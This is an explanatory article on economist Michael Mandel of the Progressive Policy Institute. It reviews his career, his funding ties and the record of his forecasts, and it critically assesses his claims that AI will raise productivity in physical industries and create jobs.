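# Michael Mandel on AI, productivity growth and light-touch regulation

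## Who is Michael Mandel, and how did his earlier forecasts turn out?

Michael Mandel is an American economist who has written about technology and growth since the late 1980s, first as a journalist and since 2010 at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a centrist Democratic think tank in Washington. He is its vice president and chief economist. He is optimistic about artificial intelligence and expects it to raise productivity in industries that make and move physical things, and to create more jobs than pessimists fear. He also thinks that governments that focus on restricting AI, as he believes Europe has done, will give up growth. But he accepts that AI needs some rules and wants governments to invest in spreading it, so "light-touch" describes only part of his position.

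Michael Mandel's views on AI rest on a belief he held before today's AI existed, that Americans "suffer from too little innovation, rather than too much", as his Progressive Policy Institute staff biography, *Michael Mandel*, puts it. He has written about innovation as the source of growth for some thirty years, and events have since tested forecasts he made on that basis.

### Career and funding

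Mandel earned a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1985 and taught for four years at New York University's Stern School of Business. According to Mandel's CV (2024), he joined the magazine BusinessWeek in 1989, became its economics editor in 1992 and was its chief economist from 2001 to 2009. He wrote more than 50 cover stories there. In the 1990s he was a prominent advocate of the "New Economy", the idea that information technology had raised the rate at which the United States could grow. The publisher's description of his 2004 book *Rational Exuberance* says he was one of the first journalists to use the term, and that he used it to mean an economy that was both fast-growing and volatile.

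The Democratic Leadership Council, a group of centrist Democrats, founded the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in 1989. PPI says it earned a reputation as President Bill Clinton's "idea mill" and favours policies that are pro-worker, pro-business and pro-innovation. Its parent body is the Third Way Foundation, which is separate from the better-known think tank Third Way. The foundation's revenue was $11.1 million in 2024, up from $0.9 million in 2010, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *The Third Way Foundation Inc*. Contributions made up 87% of the 2024 figure. Mandel's salary was $240,000.

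Those figures don't include donors' names, so most of what the public knows about PPI's money comes from company disclosures and journalists. The Tech Transparency Project (2021), in *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding*, counted PPI among 58 groups that had received money from Google, Facebook and Amazon since 2015, and accused it of giving the companies cover against their critics. Amazon still supports PPI, and its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists PPI among groups that received $10,000 or more. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), a list of the groups that receive the most from its policy team, includes the Third Way Foundation. The Intercept (2019), in *Exxon Mobil Is Funding Centrist Democratic Think Tank, Disclosures Reveal*, reported that PPI also received $50,000 from Exxon Mobil in 2018 and yearly gifts from the drug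 industry's trade association, which peaked at $265,000 in 2016. PPI's executive director, Lindsay Lewis, replied that it accepts only general support from companies and does no paid-for research.

Funding from technology companies is arguably weak evidence that money shaped anybody's conclusions, because the sums are mostly unknown and both Amazon and Google also fund Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for tougher rules on large platforms. But Mandel's subjects at PPI include e-commerce, mobile apps and platform regulation, where these donors have a great deal at stake, so there is good reason to check his numbers against independent ones.

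Lewis's assurance also covers only PPI. Since 2010 Mandel has been president of South Mountain Economics, a consulting firm that studies new occupations and industries, where he has done sponsored work. He first estimated the size of the "app economy", the jobs that depend on making, maintaining and supporting mobile applications, in a South Mountain study for TechNet (2012), a policy network of technology chief executives. He put the total at about 466,000 American jobs, up from zero in 2007. He later continued these estimates at PPI and extended them to about twenty countries.

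### The Internet depression that half arrived

Nearly all of Mandel's forecasts concern labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, or per worker where hours are not available. Over long periods it limits how fast wages and living standards can rise, and small differences in its growth compound. If an hour of work produces $100 worth of goods and services today, it will produce about $156 worth in thirty years with growth of 1.5% a year, and about $210 worth with growth of 2.5%. The extra percentage point would hardly be noticeable in any single year, but after thirty years it makes the economy about a third larger for the same hours of work.

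By 2000 many commentators thought that the United States had moved permanently from the slower path to the faster one. Mandel had helped persuade them, but that October he published *The Coming Internet Depression*, which argued that the gains could reverse. An announcement on the nettime mailing list (2000) used his change of mind as a selling point, describing him as a leading New Economy proponent who now predicted a bust.

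Mandel linked productivity to finance. During the 1990s venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, put large sums into technology start-ups. The start-ups hired many people, brought out new products and forced established companies to compete, and productivity rose. Investors kept putting money in because they expected large gains later. As Publishers Weekly put it in a review of the book, they were betting on more than the profits of existing companies from existing products. High share prices therefore funded innovation, and the promise of innovation supported share prices, so if either weakened, the other would too.

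In a Wall Street Journal review, *How to Think About Dot-Coms Coming Down*, L. Gordon Crovitz (2000) set out the order in which Mandel expected this to happen. Technology shares would fall steeply and large corporations would cut their spending on technology. The price of computing, which had been dropping for decades, would level off or even rise. Venture capital would disappear for good, and with it the market for new share listings. Established companies would then face fewer new competitors, innovation would taper off and productivity growth would slow. The Federal Reserve, which had only imprecise measures of the new industries, could easily misjudge its response, and the slump would spread to the rest of the economy. According to the publisher's description on AbeBooks, Mandel compared information technology with the car industry of the 1920s, whose "hypergrowth" had carried the whole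 economy until the industry returned to a normal pace.

As a remedy, Mandel, who is now associated with light regulation, urged more public spending on research. He also thought that government might "have to take a hand in the high-tech sector" to stabilise it, though he did not think this politically feasible at the time. Crovitz, who was a senior executive at Dow Jones, found Mandel's outlook too pessimistic. He pointed out that the United States had once had more than 200 carmakers, and that cars kept improving as most of the firms disappeared. He thought slower but sustainable growth was more likely.

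Mandel was right about share prices, and his timing was good. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value between its peak in March 2000 and the book's publication, then two-thirds of what remained by October 2002. Companies also cut their spending on equipment and software in 2001 and 2002, as he had predicted.

The depression did not come. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, found that one lasted from March to November 2001. Output for the whole year still grew by about 1%. The labour market took longer to recover, and unemployment reached 6.3% in mid-2003, compared with around 25% in 1933. The Federal Reserve may deserve part of the credit, as it cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. Crovitz came closer on the wider economy. Basic Books reissued the book in October 2001 as *The Internet Depression*,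 dropping "Coming" from the title and adding a blurb about a downturn that had "wreaked havoc across the entire economy".

Mandel's forecast did worst on productivity, the part that matters most for judging his later work. In official figures, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by an average of more than 3% a year from 2001 to 2004, at least as fast as in the boom. Some of that growth came from employers who kept cutting staff until the middle of 2003 while output recovered. But productivity growth did not collapse when share prices and venture capital did, so the link on which Mandel had built his argument failed to hold over those years. Computing also kept getting cheaper. By official statistics that Mandel later quoted, consumer computer prices fell by an average of 22% a year between 1998 and 2007. The strong form of his prediction about venture capital was wrong,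 since the industry survived, but he could fairly write in 2009 that investment had more or less stagnated since 2001 and that few technology start-ups had gone public.

### From exuberance to an innovation shortfall

Four years after the warning, Mandel again made the case for growth in *Rational Exuberance* (2004). The title reversed "irrational exuberance", the phrase Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had used in December 1996 to question the level of share prices. The subtitle spoke of silencing "the enemies of growth". The book was about what Mandel called exuberant growth, which comes from breakthrough technologies and disrupts existing businesses. This was a smaller change of position than it seems, because in the 2000 book he had already described "the ability and willingness to take bigger risks" as the soul of the New Economy, and had worried that the downturn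 would test it. In 2004, after the downturn, he was defending that willingness to take risks.

Capitalism Magazine's reviewer took the enemies in *Rational Exuberance* (2004) to be Greenspan and other economic naysayers, respected economists who habitually underestimate how fast a vigorous economy can grow. The reviewer wrote that history had proved Greenspan "dead wrong" because shares went on rising for three years after his 1996 remark. That is weak evidence, since by October 2002 the Nasdaq was lower than on the day Greenspan spoke. The reviewer's point about growth holds up better, because productivity had kept rising quickly through the crash and the official figures in 2004 supported optimism.

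Five years later, during the financial crisis, Mandel no longer trusted those figures. In *Innovation Interrupted*, a June 2009 BusinessWeek article that ran online as "The Failed Promise of Innovation in the U.S.", Mandel (2009) questioned whether the previous decade had been an era of rapid innovation. He now thought that, outside information technology, it mostly had not been. In 1998 the news had been full of gene therapy, fuel-cell cars, satellite Internet and tiny machines on silicon chips, but little of it had reached the market on time. His main example was Organogenesis, a Massachusetts company that won approval in 1998 to sell a living skin substitute for wounds that would not heal. The product cost more to make than it sold for, and the company could not work out how to ship living cells reliably. It was bankrupt by 2002 and recovered only after a new chief executive had spent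 years on manufacturing and logistics.

No official index of innovation exists, so Mandel assembled indirect evidence for the years from 1998 to 2007:

- After inflation, the share index for large drug and biotech companies fell by 32%, and the one for information technology by 29%.
- American trade in advanced technology products went from a $30 billion surplus to a $53 billion deficit.
- Real earnings of workers with a bachelor's degree rose by only 0.4% over the whole period, and those of young graduates fell by 2.8%.
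- Death rates in most age groups under 65 improved more slowly than in the decade before, and for people aged 45 to 54 the rate was slightly higher in 2006 than in 1998.

Mandel conceded that each of these has other possible explanations. For instance, obesity could account for the death rates, and the trade figures omit services. The share prices are weaker evidence than he allowed. He measured them from the end of 1998, when the technology boom was well under way, so some of the later fall reversed the overvaluation he had warned about in 2000. The earnings and trade figures are stronger evidence, though they could also reflect the movement of production to Asia, which Mandel discussed too.

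Mandel then estimated that output per full-time worker had grown by about 1.3% a year from 1998 to 2007, not the official 1.7%. One reason for the difference was that two financial bubbles had inflated the measured output of finance and property. The other, based on research by Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson of Columbia University, was a flaw in import prices. Statisticians calculate the real volume of imports by dividing spending on them by a price index, so if the index misses part of a fall in prices, the volume comes out too low. Because imports are subtracted when calculating gross domestic product, undercounting them makes domestic output, and therefore productivity, look higher than it was. Consumer prices for computers fell by 22% a year, for example, while the import price index for computers fell by only 8%. The correction affected manufacturing most, and Mandel cut its output growth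 from 2.6% a year to 0.8%. He added that the exact size of these revisions depended on assumptions about true import prices.

The revision also reversed his older theory. In 2000 he had argued that a financial collapse would choke off innovation, but now he argued that weak innovation had helped cause one. In his account, households, bankers and foreign lenders had borrowed and lent in expectation of a technological boom that never fully came, and in September 2008 they lowered their expectations. Paul Romer, a Stanford economist known for his work on innovation, told Mandel that he saw the direct causes in the regulatory system, and that the question was why markets had so badly mispriced the risk of a housing collapse. Romer's account is simpler. Mandel's might explain why people were so optimistic, but he offered it only as "a plausible narrative", and the article contains no test of it.

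Mandel's diagnosis was more influential than his forecasts had been. The economist Tyler Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) brought the idea of a long innovation slowdown to a wide public. According to American Affairs, Cowen dedicated it to Mandel and the investor Peter Thiel, "who have blazed the way". Mandel continued to make the argument after moving to the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI). In PPI's *Why the Jobs Crisis Is Actually an Innovation Crisis*, he attributed a large part of the shortage of jobs to the slow commercialisation of biotech, alternative energy and advanced materials.

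He had not given up on these technologies, and in the 2009 article he called many of them "simply delayed". He also argued there that lasting growth would need breakthroughs beyond computing, because no past industrial revolution had relied on a single technology. Official productivity growth in the 2010s was little more than 1% a year, which supported his diagnosis more than his optimism. In 2017 he again forecast a boom, this time expecting it to come from the physical industries that information technology had changed least.

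## Why does Mandel expect AI to raise productivity in physical industries?

Mandel argued that growth was slow in the 2010s because most of the American economy had hardly begun to use information technology (IT). In *The Coming Productivity Boom* (2017), he and Bret Swanson, who runs the research firm Entropy Economics, predicted that cheap sensors, cloud computing, AI and robots would do for factories, farms and hospitals what the Internet had done for media and finance. The report was commissioned by the Technology CEO Council, an advocacy group for the heads of companies such as Dell, IBM, Intel and Oracle. Those companies stood to sell much of the equipment that Mandel and Swanson wanted other industries to buy.

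### Two economies

Economists studying IT had usually sorted industries by whether they produced it, used it heavily or used it little. Mandel and Swanson thought this was out of date because every industry now used IT, so they sorted industries by what they sold. Digital industries are those whose main output can easily be digitized and delivered over the Internet, such as software, finance, media and professional services. Physical industries are the rest of the private sector, including services such as health care, education, hotels and restaurants.

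| | Digital industries | Physical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of private-sector jobs | 25% | 75% |
| Share of private-sector output | 30% | 70% |
| Share of private-sector IT investment | 70% | 30% |
| Labour productivity growth per year, 2000–2015 | 2.7% | 0.7% |

At those rates, the average worker in a digital industry produced about 49% more in 2015 than in 2000, while the average worker in a physical industry produced only 11% more. Digital industries also invested about seven times as much in IT per worker. The difference had grown since 1998, as digital industries raised their yearly IT investment from $173 billion to $352 billion and physical industries raised theirs from $127 billion to $151 billion. Mandel and Swanson called this difference the "information gap" and considered it a key source of the country's stagnation.

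Mandel and Swanson thought the gap had lasted so long because physical industries are much harder to digitise. A newspaper or a bank statement is already information, so a company loses little by digitising it. For a spinning jet engine, a buried oil field or the traffic of a large city, a company has to fit sensors, send the readings over a wireless network, analyse huge amounts of data quickly and then decide what to do, often with the help of computer vision or AI. They thought all these steps had only recently become cheap and good enough to use together.

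Their best example was shale oil and gas. Geologists had known about the deposits for perhaps a century, but drillers needed three-dimensional computer models to find them and steer drills into them. American oil production then rose from 5 million to 9 million barrels a day in about five years. Ride-hailing was another example. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found that Uber drivers in Los Angeles had a passenger for 64% of the miles they drove, compared with 41% for taxi drivers, because an app matched them with customers.

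In manufacturing, Mandel and Swanson hoped for new products, such as furniture that adjusts to the body or goods that a local workshop prints to order. They expected less from making existing products with fewer workers, because labour was already a fairly small part of factories' costs.

AI was one item on a long list in 2017, but by 2025 it had become the main one. In *An AI Innovation Toolbox for Governors* (Mandel, 2025), Mandel expects AI to shorten the time it takes to develop and test products. Food companies can use it to pick promising combinations of ingredients, and manufacturers can build fewer physical prototypes. But he warns that adoption will probably be "costly and slow", because when one step of a business speeds up, another step still holds it back. A drug company that produces its marketing presentations faster, for example, still has to wait for its clinical trials.

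### How the forecast works

Mandel and Swanson's main estimate was that the physical industries could add 0.7 percentage points a year to economic growth for 15 years. An economy that grows by 2% a year will be about 35% larger after 15 years. At 2.7% a year it will be about 49% larger, which is about 11% bigger than it would have been at the slower rate. American output was about $18.7 trillion in 2016, so the extra output would be $2.7 trillion a year by 2031, in 2016 dollars.

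The 0.7 points came from the report's appendix, which calculated how much growth the physical industries had lost and assumed that they could get it back. The estimate was not based on a study of what sensors or AI can do. The calculation used a new official dataset that divides the growth of 63 industries among its sources, such as IT equipment, software, other capital, and workers with and without degrees. Growth that these inputs cannot explain is called multifactor productivity.

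Mandel and Swanson defined the "total IT effect" as the sum of what IT capital and multifactor productivity in the physical industries contributed to economic growth. IT capital contributed 0.27 points a year from 1998 to 2004, but only 0.12 points from 2004 to 2014. The contribution of multifactor productivity fell from 0.34 points to minus 0.22. The total therefore fell by 0.71 points, from 0.61 to minus 0.10. For their projection, Mandel and Swanson assumed that the effect would return to its 1998–2004 level from 2017.

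That name is too strong, because multifactor productivity accounts for 0.56 of the 0.71 points and is a residual. It includes gains from reorganising a business around new technology, which is why the authors counted it, but also changes in management, swings in demand and errors in the data. During the weak decade's recession, the worst since the 1930s, many companies had more staff and equipment than they could use. If the physical industries recovered only the 0.15 points that came directly from IT capital, the economy would be about 2% larger by 2031, rather than 11%.

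The authors also treated similar slowdowns differently. The contribution of IT and multifactor productivity in the digital industries had fallen too, from 0.64 points to 0.24, and they suggested that growth there might have settled down after the arrival of the Internet. The same could be true of physical industries, where much of the earlier growth came from shops and wholesalers computerising their ordering and stock control, a change each company can make only once.

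### Does low investment explain slow growth?

Mandel's argument holds only if low IT investment causes slow productivity growth. But companies in physical industries may invest little because computers do less for them. Economists tend to suspect this second explanation. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, gave a reason when reviewing the report in April 2017. If more IT investment were profitable, companies would already have made it, just as somebody would already have picked up a $20 bill on the pavement. Krugman similarly argues in *Europe’s Tech Lag* that it is much easier to make a computer 100 times faster than to help a hairdresser cut hair 100 times faster.

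The record of retail and wholesale, the first physical industries to try Mandel's remedy, supports both views. They were among the biggest spenders on IT before the financial crisis, and their productivity grew by more than 4% a year between 1995 and 2005, which shows that IT can transform a physical industry. But growth then fell to between 1% and 2%. Mandel and Swanson themselves blamed the physical part of the job, because workers still had to drive the goods through traffic, park and deliver them to the door.

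Their figures on cloud computing also weaken the case. The investment totals leave out computing that companies rent, and physical industries increased their spending on such technology goods and services from around $225 billion in 2010 to more than $330 billion in 2015. The authors took this as an early sign of the boom. But it also means that the information gap was smaller than the investment figures suggest, and that a nearly 50% increase in spending had not yet raised productivity much. Manufacturing productivity, as first reported, grew by 0.2% in 2015 and 0.3% in 2016.

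The gap may not be permanent. Conversable Economist attributed the delay partly to causes other than technology. Manufacturers had spent the 2000s cutting costs by moving production abroad, hospitals and universities were resistant to change, and the recession had discouraged investment. Mandel also blamed heavy regulation in a Wall Street Journal article, *Robots Will Save the Economy* (2017). These obstacles could go away, but better sensors and AI would not remove them.

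The comparison also depends on Mandel and Swanson's decision to count computer and electronics manufacturing as digital, although it makes physical goods, and all other manufacturing as physical. This matters because productivity has grown much faster in computer-making than in the rest of manufacturing. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, found that multifactor productivity in the industry grew by 7.4% a year from 1997 to 2009. The industry accounts for nearly all of American manufacturing's productivity growth since 1987.

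Mandel and Swanson classified computer-making, the one spectacular success in manufacturing, as digital rather than physical, which raised the digital average and lowered the physical one. This choice doesn't explain the whole gap. The appendix leaves out computer-making, and the remaining digital industries still contributed more to growth than the physical ones after 2004, despite being a much smaller part of the economy. But the headline figures of 2.7% and 0.7% count computer-making as digital, so they exaggerate how much better an industry does by selling something digital.

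### What has happened since 2017

Mandel's own later figures are discouraging. His October 2025 report, which proposes AI extension programmes to help small firms adopt the technology, includes official productivity growth rates for three physical industries:

| Average growth per year | Manufacturing | Construction | Crop and animal production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2003 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
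| 2003–2013 | 2.2% | -1.3% | 1.8% |
| 2013–2023 | -0.6% | -0.2% | -1.1% |

The last decade in the table begins four years before the boom was due, so it is an imperfect test of the forecast, but it is still strong evidence against a boom in these industries. Manufacturing productivity could have grown by even 1% a year from 2017 to 2023 only if it had fallen by about 3% a year from 2013 to 2017, and the figures published at the time show no sign of such a collapse. However, Mandel picked these industries because they had lagged, and the table leaves out health care, retail and transport.

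The whole economy did better, growing by about 2.5% a year between 2016 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. That is closer to Mandel and Swanson's forecast of 2.7% than to the 2% they thought most economists expected. But they expected the growth to come from physical industries, and Mandel does not believe it did. In PYMNTS's March 2026 interview *AI Policy Shifts From Innovation to Economic Payoff*, he said that productivity growth was rapid in the information sector but had slowed "to close to zero" in the physical sector.

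Mandel recalled in the same interview that people had once expected digital tools to raise productivity everywhere. "We can't do that again," he said of the failure to spread the gains. He was talking about the early years of the information revolution, but he made the same mistake two decades later in his 2017 report. He thought then that the boom might already have begun. As a result of that mistake, he now argues that the United States cannot rely on private capital alone to produce the boom.

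### How much of the slowdown is real?

Another possible defence of the forecast is that productivity did rise and statisticians missed it. Mandel has often criticised official figures. In a 2006 BusinessWeek cover story he argued that they understated the economy's strength by ignoring much of what companies spend on intangibles such as research and brands, but in 2009 he argued that they overstated productivity. In a 2012 paper for PPI he proposed counting data as a third kind of output alongside goods and services, because the existing categories missed much of its growth.

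In their 2017 report, Mandel and Swanson concluded that most of the productivity slowdown was real rather than a measurement error. They accepted research by Chad Syverson, and by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, which found that even generous allowances for free digital services and better health could not account for the slowdown. Mandel made a narrower complaint in 2026, when he told PYMNTS that governments had designed the national accounts to find out how much a country could produce for war while still supplying consumers, and that nobody had a sensible way of tracking its capacity to produce software. Better measures of that capacity would mainly add to what is known about the digital industries.

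Manufacturing may be an exception. In *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?* (2025), Brad DeLong argued that it had done much better than official figures suggest. He relied on an early draft of the paper by Atalay and colleagues, which started from a gap between two price indices. Consumer prices for televisions fell by 15.4% a year from 1997 to 2023, but the index of American producers' prices for audio and video equipment fell by only 1.1% a year. Statisticians make more adjustments for improved quality in consumer prices than in producers' prices. If they miss some of the improvement in what factories make, they will underestimate real output.

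Atalay and colleagues corrected the prices of both the products that factories sell and the parts and machines that they buy. After these corrections, which partly cancel out, they estimated that official figures understate growth in manufacturing's multifactor productivity by 0.65 points a year. Mandel reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, when he used a similar disagreement over computer prices to cut his estimate of manufacturing growth, but he had corrected only import prices. Atalay and colleagues assumed that import prices had even larger errors than domestic ones, and still found that the correction to factories' own output mattered more.

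Their result does not support Mandel's forecast, though. Even with the correction, manufacturing's multifactor productivity grew by only 0.5% a year from 2009 to 2023, compared with 2.0% from 1997 to 2009. The largest correction, 5.5 points a year, is for computers and electronics, which Mandel counts as digital, and Atalay and colleagues found that official figures slightly overstate growth outside manufacturing. So the correction would probably widen the gap between digital and physical industries. They also acknowledge that their method is indirect, because it assumes that consumer prices are the more accurate ones.

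### Does AI show up in the figures yet?

American productivity has been growing faster recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported an annual growth rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but the rate for manufacturing was just 0.3%. Single quarters are erratic, but this is the pattern Mandel has been complaining about.

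Most economists who have looked for AI's contribution to productivity growth think it is still small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve concluded that the pickup in productivity growth probably reflects developments that came before generative AI spread, though they expect the technology to have large and lasting effects eventually.

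Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers an alternative explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% after 2022, but output grew no faster. Companies added far fewer hours of work instead. Luck thinks many had kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later let the excess go. He found that industries that had kept the most extra labour through 2021 slowed their hiring most afterwards. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries slowed hiring most or which became more productive. If he is right, the gains will stop once companies have shed their spare workers.

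Luck's evidence is good for the start of the acceleration but weaker for the present. His productivity figures for individual industries end in 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents, and most of the Federal Reserve staff's analysis dates from June 2026. There are narrower signs of an effect. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in that sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. But the information sector is digital, and so far AI seems to be helping most where IT had already helped. Mandel's argument depends on AI helping most where IT had not.

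Mandel could reply that factories take longer. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026) that most businesses using AI were still experimenting or running pilots. *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, published in World Commerce Review, adds that manufacturers' productivity tends to follow a J-shape after they adopt a technology, dipping while they adjust and rising later if they persist. This is a reasonable argument for patience, but without a date for the rise, it can excuse almost any disappointing figure. Mandel and Swanson did give a date, 2031, for the economy as a whole.

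Robots would be the most direct way for AI to raise output per hour in factories. They were a minor purchase when Mandel wrote his forecast. In 2016, robot makers shipped 31,000 of them to North American customers, worth $1.8 billion, while companies spent about $300 billion on industrial equipment and manufacturing buildings. Mandel and Swanson saw enormous potential in robots spreading to new industries. But Atalay and colleagues note that measured multifactor productivity in American manufacturing fell slightly between 2009 and 2023, even though the sector has come to use robots more heavily over the last quarter of a century. Robots that take on more varied work with the help of AI will also have to be very reliable. One that packed 5,000 parts a day and mishandled 2% of them would leave workers 100 mistakes to fix.

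## Why does Mandel think AI will create jobs, and what should governments do?

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned on the news site Axios that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear because of AI, and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Mandel (2025), in *Why AI Is Not About to Kill the Job Market*, replied the next month that he found this "highly unlikely". He gave four reasons:

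- Past forecasts of mass job losses from technology were premature, and job gains often followed. Many people expected online shopping to destroy retail work, for example, but warehouses and delivery companies hired more people than shops lost.
- Companies usually take years to adopt a new technology, so Amodei's period is far too short.
- AI could expand the industries that provide expensive necessities, such as housing, food, transport and care for children and the elderly. They would then need more workers, including people without degrees.
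- Since 2019, a third of the net new jobs for graduates have gone to people born abroad. If the Trump administration cuts off that supply, employers are more likely to face a shortage of skilled workers than a surplus.

Slow adoption would only postpone job losses, along with the productivity gains Mandel hopes for. Lower immigration would hold down unemployment by reducing the number of people looking for work, without adding jobs. So his case for job creation rests on the history of online shopping and the growth of industries such as construction.

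An industry that becomes more productive needs more workers only if its output grows faster than its output per worker. If AI and robots doubled what a builder produces in an hour, construction employment would rise only if Americans bought more than twice as much construction. That is possible for housing, which is scarce and expensive in many cities. It is less likely for food, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. American farms have produced more with fewer workers for most of the past century.

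### Did online shopping create jobs?

Mandel's main precedent is e-commerce. Mandel (2017), in *How Ecommerce Creates Jobs and Reduces Income Inequality*, estimated that e-commerce gained 400,000 jobs between December 2007 and June 2017, while physical shops lost 140,000. He counted every 40 hours of weekly work as one job. About two-thirds of the new jobs were in warehousing. He attributed all of that industry's growth to online shopping because, he reasoned, retailers had little need for more ordinary warehouses after the recession. He accepted that some of the jobs might have had another cause.

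He explained the gain by pointing out that customers do most of the work of shopping without pay. In 2016 Americans spent about 1.2 billion hours a week shopping, more than the 950 million paid hours in retail, wholesale, transport and warehousing combined. When they order online, warehouse workers and drivers do part of this work for wages. In Mandel's example, 30 people who each take two hours to buy a shirt spend 60 unpaid hours in total, but a warehouse worker and a driver can fill all 30 orders in six paid hours.

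Mandel argued that this switch makes economic sense when V > N + W/β. V is the value people put on an hour of their own time, W is the hourly wage of e-commerce workers, and β is the number of unpaid hours that one paid hour replaces, which is ten in the example. N is the non-labour cost of replacing an unpaid hour, such as the cost of vans and buildings. At a wage of $15, the labour needed to save a customer an hour would cost $1.50.

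The new employers did grow quickly. Brookings' *Amazon's recent hiring spree puts new focus on warehouse jobs* used Mandel's categories and found that employment in them rose by 48% from 2010 to 2016, compared with about 12% for all private industries. But shops employ far more people, and growth was much slower when they are included. According to tables in the 2017 paper, paid hours in retail and warehousing combined rose by 8.7 million a week from 2007 to 2016, or 1.7%, while hours in the whole private sector rose by 212 million, or 5.3%. Retail and warehousing supplied about 4% of the additional hours, although they accounted for about 13% of all private-sector hours.

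The later figures look similar. Mandel says that poorly paid retail sales jobs fell by 15–20% between 2017 and 2024, while retail, fulfilment and local delivery together gained 1 million jobs. The United States gained roughly 11 million jobs over those years, so these industries provided about 9% of the increase, again somewhat less than their share of employment.

Mandel correctly said there would be no "retail apocalypse" when many commentators were predicting one. He told a columnist in BusinessMirror's *E-commerce as a jobs engine* (2017) that the result surprised even him. But the rest of the economy created most of the new jobs. Online shopping is a good precedent for technology changing an industry without mass unemployment, but a weaker one for technology speeding up job creation.

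Mandel and his critics also disagree about how good the jobs were. In 19 counties where new fulfilment centres dominated warehouse employment, Mandel found that warehouse workers earned 31% more than shop workers. Part of the difference came from longer hours. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a non-profit critical of Amazon, estimated that the company's warehouses paid only 3% more per hour than the average retail sales job. Mandel replied that the institute had compared Amazon's base pay, as reported by workers on Glassdoor, with government figures for shop pay that included commissions. When he used Glassdoor for both, Amazon paid $12.53 an hour and four large retailers paid between $9.34 and $9.98. His reply is convincing on pay, at least for those retailers.

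Mandel acknowledged that the work was hard, but his figures don't measure its effect on workers. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon disputed the report.

### How Mandel counts app jobs

Mandel's app economy estimates are less useful as evidence about job creation. Official statistics have no category for app work, so he searches online job advertisements for skills such as programming for iPhones or Android. He then estimates the number of technical jobs from the usual ratio of advertisements to employment. He also adds support jobs at the same companies, such as those in sales or human resources, and jobs elsewhere that the companies and their workers support through their spending.

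In the 2012 study he assumed one support job for every technical job, and one job elsewhere for every two jobs at app companies. This turned about 155,000 technical jobs into a total of 466,000 jobs, two-thirds of which came from the assumptions. TechNet sponsored that study. The wireless industry's trade association and a group representing app developers sponsored a follow-up that divided the jobs by state. Google, one of PPI's donors, runs one of the two main app stores.

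The method shows that many people do app work, but not how many more people have jobs because of apps. A programmer who switches from writing desktop software to writing apps raises the count of app jobs without raising total employment. Because Mandel starts from zero in 2007, every app job looks like an addition to total employment.

### What has happened since Amodei's warning?

Amodei's prediction runs until the middle of 2030, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. Continued low unemployment wouldn't by itself show that AI is creating jobs, because lower immigration could also keep unemployment low.

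The early evidence is most worrying for young workers. Beck Holtzman's *Measuring AI's Impact on Workers Requires a Better-Funded BLS* (2026), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, compares several studies. Stanford researchers found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed workers between 2022 and 2025. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no major disruption to the labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The European Investment Bank studied about 12,800 European and American firms and found that those adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment.

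All three findings could be true. Young people in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a sixth of their jobs with little effect on the national figures. Companies can also keep their total staff steady while hiring fewer beginners. AI may not have caused the Stanford result, because technology companies cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022. Researchers at Brookings consider the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive.

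Better data would help, but Holtzman notes that the budget of the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell by 13.8% after inflation between 2016 and 2025, and that modernising its main household survey would cost another $60 million a year. For now, the broadest studies support Mandel, but the job losses researchers have found are among the entry-level workers Amodei was most worried about.

### Why isn't private investment enough?

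Mandel wants AI to reach the physical industries, where productivity has been weakest, but he doubts that private investors will take it there without help, even though they are spending a lot on AI. Since 2012, the Progressive Policy Institute has published Investment Heroes, an annual ranking that uses company accounts to estimate capital expenditure in the United States. The 2026 edition estimates that the top 25 companies invested $520.4 billion in 2025, up 29.2% from the previous year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft accounted for more than $269 billion of this, and their spending rose by 61.1%.

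In *The AI Investment Surge and Manufacturing* (2025), Mandel had projected $240 billion for those four companies and Apple together, so the boom was larger than he expected. By comparison, the car industry invested $29 billion in American buildings and equipment in 2023.

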